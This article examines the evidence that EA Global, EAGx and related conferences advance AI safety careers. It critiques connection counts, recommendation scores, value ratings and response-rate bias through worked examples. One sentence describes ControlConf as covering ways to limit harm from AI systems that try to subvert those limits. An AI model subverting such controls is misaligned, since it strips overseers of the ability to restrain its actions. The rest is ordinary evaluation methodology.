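# Connection counts and attendee surveys as evidence that conferences help AI safety careers

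## What conferences are meant to do for AI safety careers

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide where their money and careers will do the most good. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and many people who work on it have taken part in EA groups, courses or conferences. Organisers in both fields hold conferences and workshops, partly to help attendees find jobs, collaborators and funding. They publish attendance, satisfaction scores, counts of new connections and costs per attendee as evidence that the events move people into useful work.

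The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the non-profit that runs the effective altruism movement's main conference series, EA Global, publishes the fullest data. Its post *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) reports over 18,000 attendees and over 155,000 "meaningful connections". Both totals start in 2018 and so leave out the first three years of the series, although an automatic summary under the post applies them to the whole decade. It is unclear from the post whether CEA counts repeat attendees once or each time they attend, which matters because many people return. Taken at face value, the totals work out at between eight and nine connections per attendee. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2021) described its method for estimating connections as multiplying attendance by the average number of new connections that attendees report.

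### The events and who pays for them

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global itself, which includes picking the speakers, reviewing applications and producing the event. Three conferences are planned for 2027, in San Francisco, London and Washington, D.C. According to CEA's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, the conferences are mainly for people who understand the core ideas of effective altruism and already act on them, many of them in related jobs. Each conference lasts a weekend and includes talks and workshops, but many attendees spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings, which they book through an app after looking through each other's profiles.

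EAGx conferences are regional. Local teams choose the content and the attendees, while CEA supplies money, support and the app. The audience is broader, mixing professionals from the region with people who know the basic ideas and want to learn what to do with them. *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (Keßeler and the EAGx team, 2026) reports 67 of these conferences between 2016 and the end of April 2026, the largest of which drew 935 people in Boston in 2022. Since 2024 CEA has also supported EA Summits, one-day introductory events where most attendees are new to the ideas. In 2025, 2,943 different people attended EA Global events, 3,238 attended EAGx events and 1,095 attended Summits (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026, *CEA is growing again*).

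Retreats are much smaller. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* covers seven that CEA funded in the second half of 2022, with 129 attendees in total. Most were for organisers of EA groups. One was for people in France concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and another was on wild animal policy.

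None of these events is for AI safety alone, but FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, runs separate events that are. Its Alignment Workshops bring researchers together with people from government and industry. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* reports over 300 attendees at the workshop, which was held just before the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and its *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports more than 200. FAR.AI also hosts specialised meetings. ControlConf, in Berkeley, covers techniques for limiting the harm an AI system can do even when the system tries to subvert them. The *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* of September 2026 brought doctoral students and early-career scholars together with faculty and AI safety experts. It was invitation-only, though people could request a place.

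The stated aims of these workshops differ from CEA's. FAR.AI's *Events* page lists sharing early results, informing policy, and building lasting connections between industry, academia, government and non-profits, but not moving people into jobs. A count of hires would therefore measure something that FAR.AI does not claim as a purpose of the workshops, though a doctoral student who attends one may well come away with a job lead.

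Attendees cover part of the cost of these conferences. The default ticket for EA Global is $500, though students and people looking for work can ask for a free one, and most EAGx events offer free entry and suggest a donation. CEA puts the cost of running an event at between $500 and $2,000 per person, with EA Global at the upper end. Donors cover most of the rest. In a 2023 fundraising appeal, CEA reported that about 80 per cent of its funding that year came from the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), through its programme on global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and disasters involving advanced AI. CEA's interim head knew of no case in which the foundation had asked CEA to drop an activity for straying too far from those risks, but it had declined to fund some that did. A funder with a strong interest in AI safety has therefore paid for much of a conference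 series that covers every cause. The foundation also supports events run by others. Its *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* invites proposals on subjects that include AI safety.

### From a weekend to a job

CEA holds that the people attendees meet at conferences matter more than the talks. In 2021 it explained that it counted connections because past surveys, including one by Open Philanthropy, had suggested that links between individuals were the key source of impact from its events. The Open Philanthropy survey, from 2020, covered influences on people who work to improve the long-term future. According to CEA, the survey placed it in the top tier of those influences, and about half of the value attributed to CEA came through conferences. In 2023 the manager of EA Global said that events have impact mainly because people form new connections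 and have conversations that shift them into higher-impact careers or get them there sooner. The manager also thought that large events probably work in ways nobody can predict, and was wary of reducing them to one route.

Conferences are meant to help AI safety careers through a series of steps. Someone attends, meets a useful contact, keeps in touch, hears of a role or gets a referral, takes the job or starts a project with the contact, and then does work that would not otherwise have happened. The published figures relate to different steps, and a hypothetical example makes it easier to see which.

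Henrike is finishing a doctorate in machine learning in Delft and wants to work on AI safety. CEA admits her to EA Global in London and counts her as an attendee when she arrives. Over the weekend she has fourteen one-to-one meetings, including one with Tom, an engineer at a small organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Afterwards she fills in CEA's questionnaire and reports nine new connections, meaning people she would now feel comfortable asking for a favour. Tom is one of them. She also gives the event nine out of ten when asked whether she would recommend it to a similar friend.

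Organisers can publish figures for these early links within weeks. A typical example is *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), by the programme's lead, Robert Harling. It reports 1,596 attendees and an average recommendation score of 9.07 from 523 survey responses, and includes a guess that more than 10,000 meetings took place. The attendance figure is the most reliable of the three. The recommendation score measures how people felt about the event, which may depend more on seeing old friends and enjoying the food than on any benefit to their careers.

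It is harder to find out whether Henrike and Tom stay in touch. In February and March 2023, CEA asked people who had attended events three to eight months earlier to report again how many connections they had made. The averages barely changed, which suggests the answers are stable, but Henrike could answer "nine" again without having spoken to any of the nine since the event. CEA also asked how many connections "might accelerate (or have accelerated)" the attendee's path to impact, for instance by leading to a job or a collaborator. This question covers hoped-for benefits as well as actual ones, so Henrike would count Tom because he has promised to tell her when his team next hires, even though he may forget.

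Suppose he doesn't. In November he sends her a vacancy and mentions her to the hiring manager, and in January she starts work. CEA might learn of this if she answers a follow-up survey sent after January or tells a member of staff. It might also find her through her LinkedIn profile. Li and colleagues used public LinkedIn data to count people who held a job that CEA classes as high-impact and who had engaged with a CEA programme in the previous three calendar years. They found about 2,700 in 2025, up from about 2,250 the year before. The count would include Henrike, but also someone with the same sort of job who had only clicked a link in CEA's newsletter, because it doesn't measure how people got their jobs.

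A conference's effect on a career can also take years to appear, too late for a follow-up survey to capture. Angelina Li, the growth report's lead author, gives an example from her own career in *10 Years of EA Global*. She volunteered at the Boston conference in 2017, and CEA's head of events wrote down her name as someone who had done well. Five years later she got a message asking whether she would consider joining the team, which a survey sent six months after the conference would have missed. Li does not think she would have ended up at CEA otherwise.

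### Outputs, outcomes and counterfactual effects

Evaluators distinguish between outputs and outcomes. An *output* is what an organiser directly delivers, such as a conference with 1,596 attendees and a schedule of meetings. An *outcome* is a change that follows for the people who came, such as Henrike's job, a grant or a joint paper. A new connection falls somewhere between the two, because it changes Henrike's life but doesn't yet help anyone else. A *proxy* is something people measure because they can't measure what they care about. CEA uses connections as a proxy for career changes. The manager of EA Global said in 2023 that the ideal target would be something like changes of career plan per dollar, weighted by their impact, but that CEA had no such measure and mostly tracked connections, attendance and other things that were easy to count.

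A *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the event. It is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can observe what Henrike would have done without the London conference. She might have seen the same vacancy on a job board and started in March, in which case the conference gained the organisation two months of her work. She might have joined another AI safety group, in which case the effect is the difference between her work in the two jobs. Or she might have gone to work at a bank. Tom's employer would then probably have hired its second choice, so the gain to AI safety is how much better Henrike is than the runner-up, plus any AI safety work the runner-up now does instead.

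Conferences can also do more harm than good, even when attendees enjoy them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran two medium-sized events in the third quarter of 2021. *CEA's events team* (2021) describes both as well received, but reports mistakes with one that were significant enough that the event's counterfactual impact "might have been negative".

CEA publishes some figures that involve a counterfactual, though they rest on self-reports from attendees and organisers. In its study of retreats and EAGx events, CEA scored the outcomes that attendees reported and adjusted each score for how likely the attendee thought the outcome was without the event. It also asked organisers what they would have done without its support, and from their answers it roughly estimated that 16 per cent of the value of the EAGx events and 35 per cent of the value of the retreats would have come about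 anyway. *10 Years of EA Global* reports that attendees rated EA Global as five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time. That rating doesn't show whether a particular outcome would have happened without the conference. Henrike could sincerely rate the conference as five times as valuable as a weekend of thesis work even if she would have found Tom's employer by herself.

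Conferences' effect on careers depends on how many connections lead to hires and how many of the people hired would have found equally good work anyway. If one in a thousand of the 155,000 connections reported since 2018 led to a hire, that would be 155 hires. At one in a hundred, it would be 1,550. If half of those people would have found equally good work anyway, either number halves. These rates are hypothetical, but the connection total is the same under all of them, so an evaluator cannot use it to determine which is closest to the truth.

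### Whose figures, and about whom

Organisers collect nearly all of this evidence about their own events. They write the questions, choose when to send them, decide which stories to print, and use the results when they ask for money. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is fairly open about the weaknesses. In its comparison of retreats and EAGx events, it warns that the outcomes are self-reported, often by a minority of participants, and tells readers to take its claims "with a big pinch of salt". Li and colleagues call their LinkedIn count a proxy and say they do not credit CEA with all the career changes in it. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), CEA acknowledges that it still needs better evaluation to judge its overall cost-effectiveness, and says it has hired a director to lead that work.

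Most of the figures also cover every cause at once, which makes it harder to tell what conferences do for AI safety in particular. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) promotes a way of thinking about how to do good more than any one answer, as its *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* explained in 2024, and its admissions and surveys reflect that. At EA Global in London in 2022, for example, CEA put on a panel about aquatic animals. The host of a popular podcast contacted one of the speakers afterwards, and CEA staff credit the panel with helping to bring attention to the welfare of farmed shrimp. A new contact from that panel and Henrike's contact with Tom would each add one to the same total.

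## Counting new connections

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) counts new connections by multiplying attendance by the average answer to a single survey question. Attendees are meant to count anyone they would now feel comfortable asking for a favour. CEA considered this a relatively high bar in 2021, when the count was its key metric for events.

EA Global (2024) later added detail to this definition in a feedback summary for that year's Bay Area conference. It gave two examples of favours: asking someone to read a blog post before publication, and proposing to work together on a project. It also said the person could be an old acquaintance whom the attendee hadn't felt comfortable contacting until the event, so a "new" connection can be between people who have known each other for years.

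Whether someone counts as a connection depends on the favour the attendee has in mind. Most people would be more willing to ask a near-stranger to read a blog post than to recommend them for a job, and an outgoing person would be more willing than a shy one to ask for either. Two attendees with similar weekends could therefore honestly report four and fifteen new connections.

### From survey answers to a total

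The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has also used the formula to forecast connections. Before EA Global in London in October 2021, it assumed that 950 people would attend in person and make 8.3 connections each, as at past in-person events, and that 850 would attend online and make four each, for a total of 11,285. About 900 people came in person and reported 10.24 connections each, while 630 attended online and reported 2.41 each, for a total of about 10,700. The forecast was only 5 per cent too high because the errors in all four inputs mostly cancelled out.

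CEA warned that totals from this method are probably too high. People who participate more actively in a conference tend to make more connections and are also more likely to fill in the survey, and the formula applies their average to everyone else. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attendees answer and report ten connections each. The formula gives a total of 10,000, but if the other 700 made six each, the true total is 7,200. CEA expected the problem to be worse at virtual events, where some people take part all weekend, others barely log in, and fewer answer the survey.

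Even so, CEA thought the count allowed some comparison between events and years. That is reasonable as long as the bias stays about the same size and the totals cover the same kinds of event. The early annual totals, which were 8,938 for 2019, 15,521 for 2020 and 17,108 for 2021, meet neither condition. The 2019 events were all in person and their total excludes EAGx, while the 2020 events were all virtual and their total includes it. An unknown part of the 74 per cent rise between those two years therefore comes from changes in what CEA counted.

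### Figures by event

The table below lists averages from several kinds of events. The Centre for Effective Altruism published the 2021 figures and, in *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*, those for 2024 as a whole. EA Global published the figures for the two Bay Area conferences. Local organisers published the rest in the EAGxBerkeley and EAGxNYC retrospectives and in Herbert's *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*.

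| Event | Date | New connections per attendee | Who or what it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Picnic, San Francisco | July 2021 | 4.6 | Social event, all causes |
| Meta Coordination Forum | September 2021 | 5.3 | 40 key people in EA movement-building |
| EAGxBerkeley | December 2022 | 8.1 | Mainly the US West Coast, with a strong AI safety programme |
| EA Global, Bay Area | 2023 | 11.5 | All causes |
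| EAGxNYC | August 2023 | 10.8 | All causes, with most interest in AI |
| EA Global, Bay Area | February 2024 | 9.05 | Global catastrophic risks |
| EA Global, three conferences | 2024 | 9.4 (27,000 ÷ 2,870) | Mostly all causes |
| EAGx conferences | 2024 | About 9 | All causes, regional |
| EAGxAmsterdam | December 2025 | 10 | All causes, over half at their first EAGx |

None of these averages is for people in AI safety alone, but three of the events come closest. EAGxBerkeley's organisers chose a strong AI safety focus because the area has many AI safety organisations and many applicants were interested in the subject. In New York, interest in AI safety and governance far exceeded interest in other causes, and the organisers had to find more AI speakers at short notice. Some attendees at the 2024 Bay Area conference complained that it gave too much attention to AI compared with other catastrophic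 risks. The averages for these three events are 8.1, 10.8 and 9.05, much the same range as for the other conferences, so they are not evidence that people interested in AI safety make unusually many or few connections.

The conference averages all fall between about eight and twelve connections per attendee, perhaps because a weekend has room for only so many conversations. The total therefore depends heavily on attendance. EAGxAmsterdam in 2025 and its predecessor in Utrecht the year before both reported ten connections per attendee, but Amsterdam's total was 36 per cent higher because it had 517 attendees to Utrecht's 380. Herbert also reports that the areas for one-to-one meetings in Amsterdam were too loud for meaningful conversation. If so, the average may be a poor guide to the quality of the conversations, since it was no lower than in Utrecht.

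The Amsterdam team's target was also ten. The EAGxCambridge organisers estimated that their event led to around 4,200 new connections, and they described the number of connections as the main metric CEA uses to evaluate its events. Organisers who know this have some reason to favour activities that raise the number, such as rounds of quick introductions, over long conversations between people who already know each other.

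Attendance can be uncertain too. EAGxBerkeley had 600 registrations and an estimated 550 to 600 attendees, so its total number of new connections could be between about 4,450 and 4,860. EAGxNYC's organisers wished they had kept better track of who attended, and their retrospective gives the average number of new connections as both 10.8 and 10.9. They also described 10.8 as the highest figure for a US event, although EA Global's figure for the Bay Area conference earlier that year is 11.5. They may have been comparing EAGxNYC only with other EAGx conferences.

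Swapcard, the conference app, offers a partial check on the survey. In New York the survey implied about 5,400 connections, while the app recorded 6,954, or 13.4 per person. The app's higher figure makes sense, because people can add a contact without feeling able to ask that person for a favour. The app may also have missed contacts who exchanged details directly at group meetups.

The Bay Area figures are harder to explain. According to EA Global, the average number of meetings attendees had through the app rose 28 per cent, from 5.26 in 2023 to 6.73 in 2024, while the average number of new connections fell 21 per cent, from 11.5 to 9.05. One possible reason is that people spent more of their meetings on existing contacts. Another is that the two figures describe different people, since the meetings come from the app's records and the 2024 connections come from 184 survey responses at a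 conference of 820. Either way, an evaluator can't use the number of meetings to estimate the number of connections.

### Reports, people and pairs

The Centre for Effective Altruism reports 2,870 attendees and about 27,000 connections across three EA Global conferences in 2024. Each connection is one person's report, so if Henrike counts Tom and Tom counts Henrike, their one relationship adds two to the total.

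Hutton notes in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* that the event's count includes both ends of a connection, and that other EAG and EAGx conferences seem to do the same. Hutton considers this reasonable because some useful connections may run in only one direction. For example, if Henrike would ask Tom about jobs but Tom can't think of anything he would ask of her, their connection adds one to the total instead of two.

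The number of separate relationships depends on how many are mutual, meaning that both people report them. Let R be the number of reports, T the number of relationships, and p the share of relationships that are mutual. A mutual relationship adds two to R and any other adds one, so R = T(1 + p), and T = R/(1 + p). With 27,000 reports, T is 13,500 if every relationship is mutual, 18,000 if half are, and 27,000 if none are. CEA could estimate p by asking a sample of attendees to name their connections and then asking the people they named whether they report the same connection.

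Halving the total is right for estimating how many pairs of people an event brought together, but simply halving it would be a mistake for someone studying careers. The contacts that lead to jobs are often between a person who wants something and a person who can provide it, and these are the most likely to be one-sided.

The 2,870 figure is for attendances. Li and colleagues count 2,294 different people at EA Global that year, so the other 576 attendances were return visits. The average was therefore 9.4 connections per attendance but nearly twelve per person. Return visits don't inflate the connection total if people answer carefully, because someone who counted a new connection in February shouldn't count the same person again in June.

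The same uncertainty applies to the 155,000 connections that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has reported for EA Global since 2018. That total could represent as few as 77,500 pairs of people, before correcting for keen attendees being more likely to answer. CEA called them "meaningful connections" in its anniversary post, but the survey question doesn't use that term. The average of about 8.6 per attendee matches the usual answers about new connections, so "meaningful" most likely means only that the attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour.

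### Quantity and quality

After the London conference of October 2021, Nuño Sempere, who had attended a few EA Globals, objected that CEA was measuring the quantity of connections and not their quality. He worried that if CEA admitted many more junior people looking for opportunities, they would mostly meet each other and might find it harder to reach the senior people who had opportunities to offer. He also suspected that connections made at such events were "a bit fake". He said that if CEA's only evaluation was this count, he would be as worried as if the careers organisation 80,000 Hours measured only how many people it had calls with, and not how their careers changed.

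A made-up conference shows how large the effect could be. It has 100 senior and 400 junior attendees, everyone has ten meetings with people picked at random, and both people report a connection after each meeting. There are 2,500 meetings, of which about 1,600 are between two juniors, 800 between a junior and a senior, and 100 between two seniors. If the organisers doubled the number of juniors, there would be 4,500 meetings, but only about 890 would be between a junior and a senior. CEA's count would rise by 80 per cent, from 5,000 to 9,000, while junior-senior meetings, which are the most likely to lead to a job, would rise by 11 per cent. Each junior would meet 1.1 seniors on average, down from two. The average number of connections per attendee would still be ten.

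Real attendees choose whom to meet, so the effect at a real conference could be smaller, or larger if everyone sends requests to the same few well-known people. Someone who replied to Sempere argued that if the extra juniors are as promising as the others, the seniors lose nothing and the event gains overall. The example partly supports this, since meetings between juniors and seniors increase. But seniors meet each other less, and the gain is much smaller than the connection count suggests. Doubling the size of a conference may well be worthwhile, but a near-doubling of connections is weak evidence for it, because the formula would give nearly that result whoever the new attendees were.

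A member of CEA's events team replied that they basically agreed with Sempere. The team regarded connections as one of its decent, measurable proxies, and was working on a way to measure whether they led somewhere. The staff member also gave some evidence against dilution. In 2021, about 80 per cent of attendees had made an important professional connection, such as a possible job, hire, funder or collaborator, which was about the same share as at earlier conferences. That is somewhat reassuring, but attendees could tick the box whether they had made one such connection or five. In the example above, many juniors would still tick it even though their average number of senior contacts had nearly halved.

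### Asking again after a few months

In 2023, a commenter on a mid-year update from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2023) compared CEA's question to asking children at the end of summer camp how many of their new friends they plan to stay in touch with. The commenter thought the number would probably be much lower if people were asked even a month later. They accepted that the count was useful for comparing events and years, but didn't find the number itself meaningful. They thought it would be more informative to wait a year and ask people how many favours they had asked of those they met.

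CEA asks attendees again after a few months and gets much the same averages. A member of its events team replied that this had surprised the team, for the reasons the commenter gave. The result is evidence against one version of the objection, that people were carried away by a good weekend and listed everyone they had enjoyed talking to. If they had, the averages should have dropped once the excitement wore off.

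A stable answer shows that people remember the number consistently, but it is weak evidence that anyone used the contacts. CEA asks how many connections people made *at the event*, and the correct answer is the same in September as in June. Even someone who considers each contact afresh is judging whether they would feel comfortable asking for a favour, and that feeling can easily outlast the relationship. Many people would feel that way about a former colleague they haven't spoken to for years.

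An average can also stay the same while individual answers change. Henrike might drop from nine to five because she has lost confidence in some of the people she met, while someone else rises from five to nine after being introduced to a contact's colleagues. The two averages may also cover different people, because those who got little out of a conference may be less likely to answer a second survey about it. CEA would have to compare each person's two answers to rule this out.

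### Impactful connections

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asks attendees about connections that might speed up their path to impact, which is closer to what its critics wanted. EA Global calls these "impactful connections". CEA reports about 11,500 of them from its 2024 conferences, or four per attendance.

The number of impactful connections is more useful for a study of careers than the total number of new connections, because it leaves out people who were just pleasant to meet. But it still counts hoped-for benefits along with actual ones, so four impactful connections could mean four job referrals or four people who said "let's stay in touch". Attendees who answer on the last day of a conference are nearly always guessing, because hardly any of their new contacts have had time to lead to anything.

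So far, the number of connections attendees class as impactful has also moved roughly in proportion to the total. Attendees classed 42 per cent of their new connections as impactful at the 2023 Bay Area conference, 42 per cent across all three conferences that year, and 46 per cent at the 2024 Bay Area conference, which concentrated on catastrophic risks. The 2024 figure fits the idea that a more focused event produces fewer but more relevant contacts. But the number of impactful connections per attendee was 4.09 in 2023 and 4.15 at the focused event, a difference far too small to support a conclusion from 184 responses.

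CEA's more recent reports put less weight on connections. *A reflection on EA Global London* ranks the 2025 conference by attendance, net cost per attendee and recommendation score, and *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* gives totals for events and attendees. Li and colleagues describe a growth model that counts participants in CEA's programmes by level of involvement. In a comment on their report, a new staff member building up CEA's internal evaluation work wrote that measuring CEA's effect on careers and donations was a top priority.

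### What to ask instead

A better survey would ask what people have done. Six months after a conference, CEA could ask attendees to think of the people they became comfortable contacting because of the event, and then put three questions to them:

- How many of these people have you spoken to or exchanged messages with in the past month?
- How many have you asked for a favour since the event, and how many of them helped?
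- Did any of that help lead to a job application, a job, a grant or a joint project?

The first question covers only a month because people can remember a month fairly well and can honestly answer zero. It would miss contacts that matter only occasionally. Someone might ask for a single referral in the third month and never write again, so the question about favours covers the whole period since the event. Even six months is sometimes too short, for example when a contact gets in touch about a job years later, so it would be worth asking a smaller sample again after two or three years.

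Suppose Henrike gets this survey shortly after Tom has sent her the vacancy. She reports contact with two of her nine connections in the past month, and says she has asked three for favours since the conference. Tom told her about the vacancy, another read a draft of her research proposal, and the third never replied. So far, these contacts have led to one job application. In CEA's existing survey, she would only report nine connections again.

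Survey answers would be easier to check if attendees named their connections. Someone in the online discussion of the London conference suggested this, along with asking attendees a year later which connections had proved valuable. CEA could then compare two answers about the same people and, with permission, ask those people whether they remember the attendee who named them. Sempere proposed a more direct test, in which a random group of attendees would contact the connections they had reported and see who replied. Attendees might reasonably object to contacting people just for a survey, but the test could be small. If 100 attendees each wrote to two people, CEA would have a rough estimate of how many connections still respond.

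## Surveying attendees: questions, timing and who answers

CEA's connection counts come from its post-event survey. The same survey produces two other figures that CEA often publishes, the average likelihood to recommend (LTR) and a rating of how good a use of time the event was. Far fewer people answer the follow-up survey CEA sends a few months later. Both surveys go to attendees from every cause, not just AI safety.

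### Likelihood to recommend

The LTR question is "How likely is it that you would recommend EA Global ... to a friend ..." Attendees answer on a scale from 0, "not at all likely", to 10, "extremely likely", and CEA averages the scores.

CEA used to turn the same answers into a Net Promoter Score, which many companies use to measure customer satisfaction. It is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. The score is 0 if everyone at a conference answers 8, but 50 if half answer 7 and half answer 9, although the average is 8 in both cases. According to *Why CEA has stopped using Net Promoter Score*, CEA switched to the average because researchers had failed to replicate the claim that the score predicts companies' growth, and because the score needs larger samples.

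The recommendation question has problems even when its answers are averaged. The same post reports that satisfaction predicts whether people will actually recommend something better than the Net Promoter Score does. It describes an alternative, the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which combines three questions: how satisfied people are overall, how far the product met their expectations, and how it compares with their ideal. A researcher who works on the EA Survey, a regular survey of the movement, commented that even one of these would probably be better than the recommendation question, though the advantage is smaller for events. Using two or three questions would also reduce random error, because one careless answer would matter less.

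The best evidence on what affects the LTR comes from SEADS (Swiss EA Data Science), which analysed CEA's event surveys from 2016 to 2020 at CEA's request. It excluded the first two years because those surveys differed too much from the later ones. SEADS sorted the remaining questions into three types: community (such as feeling welcome and meeting new people), content (such as the quality of talks) and logistics (such as the food). It then built statistical models to predict each respondent's LTR from their other answers, and checked which questions contributed most to the predictions.

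Community questions were the best predictors of LTR at the London conferences of 2018 and 2019 and at the three EAGx conferences of 2019. Content mattered more at CEA's first virtual conference, which it organised at very short notice in March 2020. At a second virtual event that June, which had an icebreaker session and more moderators, community questions were again the best predictors. But all of these links were fairly weak. The models for the in-person events explained only 13 to 21 per cent of the variation in LTR.

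SEADS also found that LTR and overall satisfaction didn't correlate well, though CEA had expected them to. Content and logistics predicted satisfaction better than they predicted LTR, and at the 2019 EAGx conferences community questions were the third-best predictor of satisfaction, far behind those two. An organiser might therefore spend more on helping people meet to raise LTR, or more on speakers and lunch to raise satisfaction.

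That advice works only if meeting people makes attendees give higher scores. SEADS acknowledged that its models could not show this, and a commenter thought it likely that some of the causation runs the other way. Someone who is already enjoying the weekend may talk to more strangers, and someone who loves effective altruism may both feel at home and recommend the event. The second explanation has slight support from the 2019 San Francisco conference, where CEA also asked attendees how strongly they would recommend effective altruism in general, and the answers correlated well with their LTR. CEA could test the causal claim by arranging introductions for a random half of first-time attendees and comparing the two halves' scores.

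Small differences between events are also hard to interpret. *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (2024) reports an average LTR of 8.78, up from 8.54 at the previous year's Bay Area conference. At the in-person conferences that SEADS studied, individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 to 1.7. With a standard deviation of 1.6 and 184 responses, chance could easily move the 2024 average by 0.2 in either direction, and the 2023 average has its own margin of error, so the rise may be due to chance. The higher score at the 2025 London conference is less likely to be due to chance, since it averaged 9.07 across 523 responses, compared with about 8.8 across the three 2024 conferences.

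### Value compared with other uses of time

CEA also asks, "To what extent was this EA Global a good use of your time", and tells attendees to compare it with what they would otherwise have done. The answer options range from "a waste of my time", meaning less than a tenth as valuable, to more than ten times as valuable. CEA first used the question at its Boston conference in 2023. It reported averages of about six times as valuable for EA Global in 2024 and five to six times for EAGx events.

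Attendees are comparing the event with whatever they would otherwise have done, which may not have been very useful. The Centre for Effective Altruism's anniversary post described this as their "best alternative use of time", which is a more demanding comparison. If Henrike would have spent the weekend watching television, an event six times as valuable could still be worth less than two good days on her thesis.

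It is also unclear how CEA gets an average from these answers, since "more than ten times" isn't a number. Suppose four of ten respondents choose that option, four say three times and two say about the same. The average is 5.4 if CEA counts the top answer as ten and 9.4 if it uses twenty, but the median is three either way.

Averages of ratios also give good experiences more weight than bad ones. If one attendee finds a conference ten times as valuable as the alternative and another finds it a tenth as valuable, the average is about five. This may matter for comparisons between conferences. Ratings at the 2024 Bay Area conference were slightly higher overall than in Boston, but more people said the event was a worse use of their time. Publishing the number of people who chose each answer would avoid both problems.

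Comparing two conferences is easier for attendees who have been to both. The 2024 Bay Area conference focused on global catastrophic risks, and CEA asked attendees how it compared with a standard EA Global. Of the respondents, 37 per cent found it more valuable, 34 per cent about the same and 9 per cent less valuable, while the other 20 per cent had never been to a standard EA Global. These answers are much more informative than a rise of 0.24 in the LTR.

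CEA nonetheless dropped the focus for 2025, partly because most respondents said they would have come anyway. Their answers are a reasonable guide to how many attendees CEA would lose by dropping the focus, but not to how many it would gain, because nobody who stayed away in 2024 filled in the survey.

### Who answers

Survey response rates vary widely. In the table below, the 2021 rates come from *The best EA Global yet and other updates* (2022) and the Australasian rate from *EAGxAustralasia 2024 public report*. The 2023 row covers the EAGx conferences and retreats that CEA compared in its cost-effectiveness study.

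| Survey | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global London 2021, in person | 666 of about 900 | 74% |
| EA Global London 2021, online | About 245 of 630 | 39% |
| EA Global Bay Area, February 2024 | 184 of 820 | 22% |
| EAGxAustralasia, November 2024 | 127 of 259 | 49% |
| EA Global London 2025 | 523 of 1,596 | 33% |
| Follow-up in early 2023, events 3–8 months earlier | About 500 of 3,697 | 14% |
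| Follow-ups to EA Global and EAGx events in 2024 | Not published | 5–10% |

The Bay Area figure was below CEA's usual rate, and the survey was still open when CEA published it.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey's average if the people who answer are like the people who don't. If they differ, the error in the average is the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the gap between the two groups. Suppose the 523 respondents in London in 2025 made ten new connections each and the other 1,073 attendees made five. The survey would report an average of ten, but the true average would be about 6.6. With the same gap, the true average would be 8.7 if 74 per cent of attendees had responded, and about 5.4 if 7.5 per cent had.

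These gaps are assumptions, and CEA has some evidence that the real gap is smaller. In 2021 it offered free books to people who completed the London survey, then compared those who answered before it announced the offer with those who answered afterward. The early respondents did not tend to report more connections. Survey researchers often make this comparison, assuming that people who need more persuading resemble those who never answer. The result is more reassuring for an event where three-quarters of attendees responded than for one where only a third did, because people who ignore every reminder may have had quite different experiences of the event from those who responded to the offer of a book.

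Changes in the response rate make it harder to compare events. *A reflection on EA Global London* calls the 9.07 in 2025 the highest LTR ever recorded for an EA Global. In-person attendees in London in 2021 gave an average of 9.1, though the online attendees' 8.1 would bring that event's overall score down. The 2021 in-person average also covers a much larger share of in-person attendees. If the 2025 nonrespondents would have given an average of 8, the average across all attendees that year would be about 8.35.

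For job outcomes, the bias could be much larger. EA Global had 2,870 attendances in 2024, so a response rate of 7.5 per cent would mean about 215 answers. Suppose 30 of the attendances led to jobs. If people with new jobs were as likely to respond as other attendees, two or three of them would answer the follow-up survey. If half of them responded because they had good news to share, 15 would answer. Scaling 15 jobs among 215 answers up to the whole audience would give an estimate of 200 jobs, nearly seven times the true number. The Centre for Effective Altruism scaled up in this way when it scored the outcomes of EAGx events and retreats, although it warned that people with unusually good or bad experiences might be missing from its survey.

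### Why answers can mislead

Even if everyone responded, some of the answers would be wrong. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), two organisers of an Australian EAGx conference, surveyed people before the event and again six months later. *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* explains this choice by listing several reasons answers can be wrong. Respondents may give the answer they think the organisers want (a *demand effect*). Attendees of CEA's events have some reason to do this, because donors have paid for most of their place and they may hope to come again. Respondents may also judge the event kindly because they already believe such events are worthwhile. The Australian results showed little change in people's behaviour, and one attendee who commented on them admitted to looking for other explanations partly because the conferences felt so valuable.

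David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, suspects that a general positive feeling about a conference or website makes people more likely to say both that they learned something important from it and that they met someone important through it. If so, evaluators can't treat the two answers as independent evidence.

Connection counts barely changed when CEA asked attendees again, so enthusiasm just after an event may not inflate them. That enthusiasm can still make attendees too optimistic about what they will do next, and people are poor at predicting their own behaviour even in ordinary circumstances.

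The wording of a question also affects the answers. *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?* (Rodriguez, 2023) analysed written answers from the roughly 500 people in the early 2023 follow-up. CEA had asked them how their new connections were valuable and what else they had got from the event. An assistant sorted the answers into categories such as making connections, learning about career options and feeling more motivated. New connections were among the most common benefits, which is unsurprising because one of the questions was about them. But when Rodriguez combined the categories into broader groups, learning was more common than connections, and general positivity was less common than he had expected.

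The ranking depends on how the responses are grouped. The learning group included enjoying particular sessions as well as finding out about careers and causes, and counting mentions gives an enjoyable talk as much weight as a change of profession. Moss added that connections did somewhat better in the EA Survey. That survey asked people for the most important thing they had learned and the most important connection they had made, so an event could produce many small lessons and still do better on connections.

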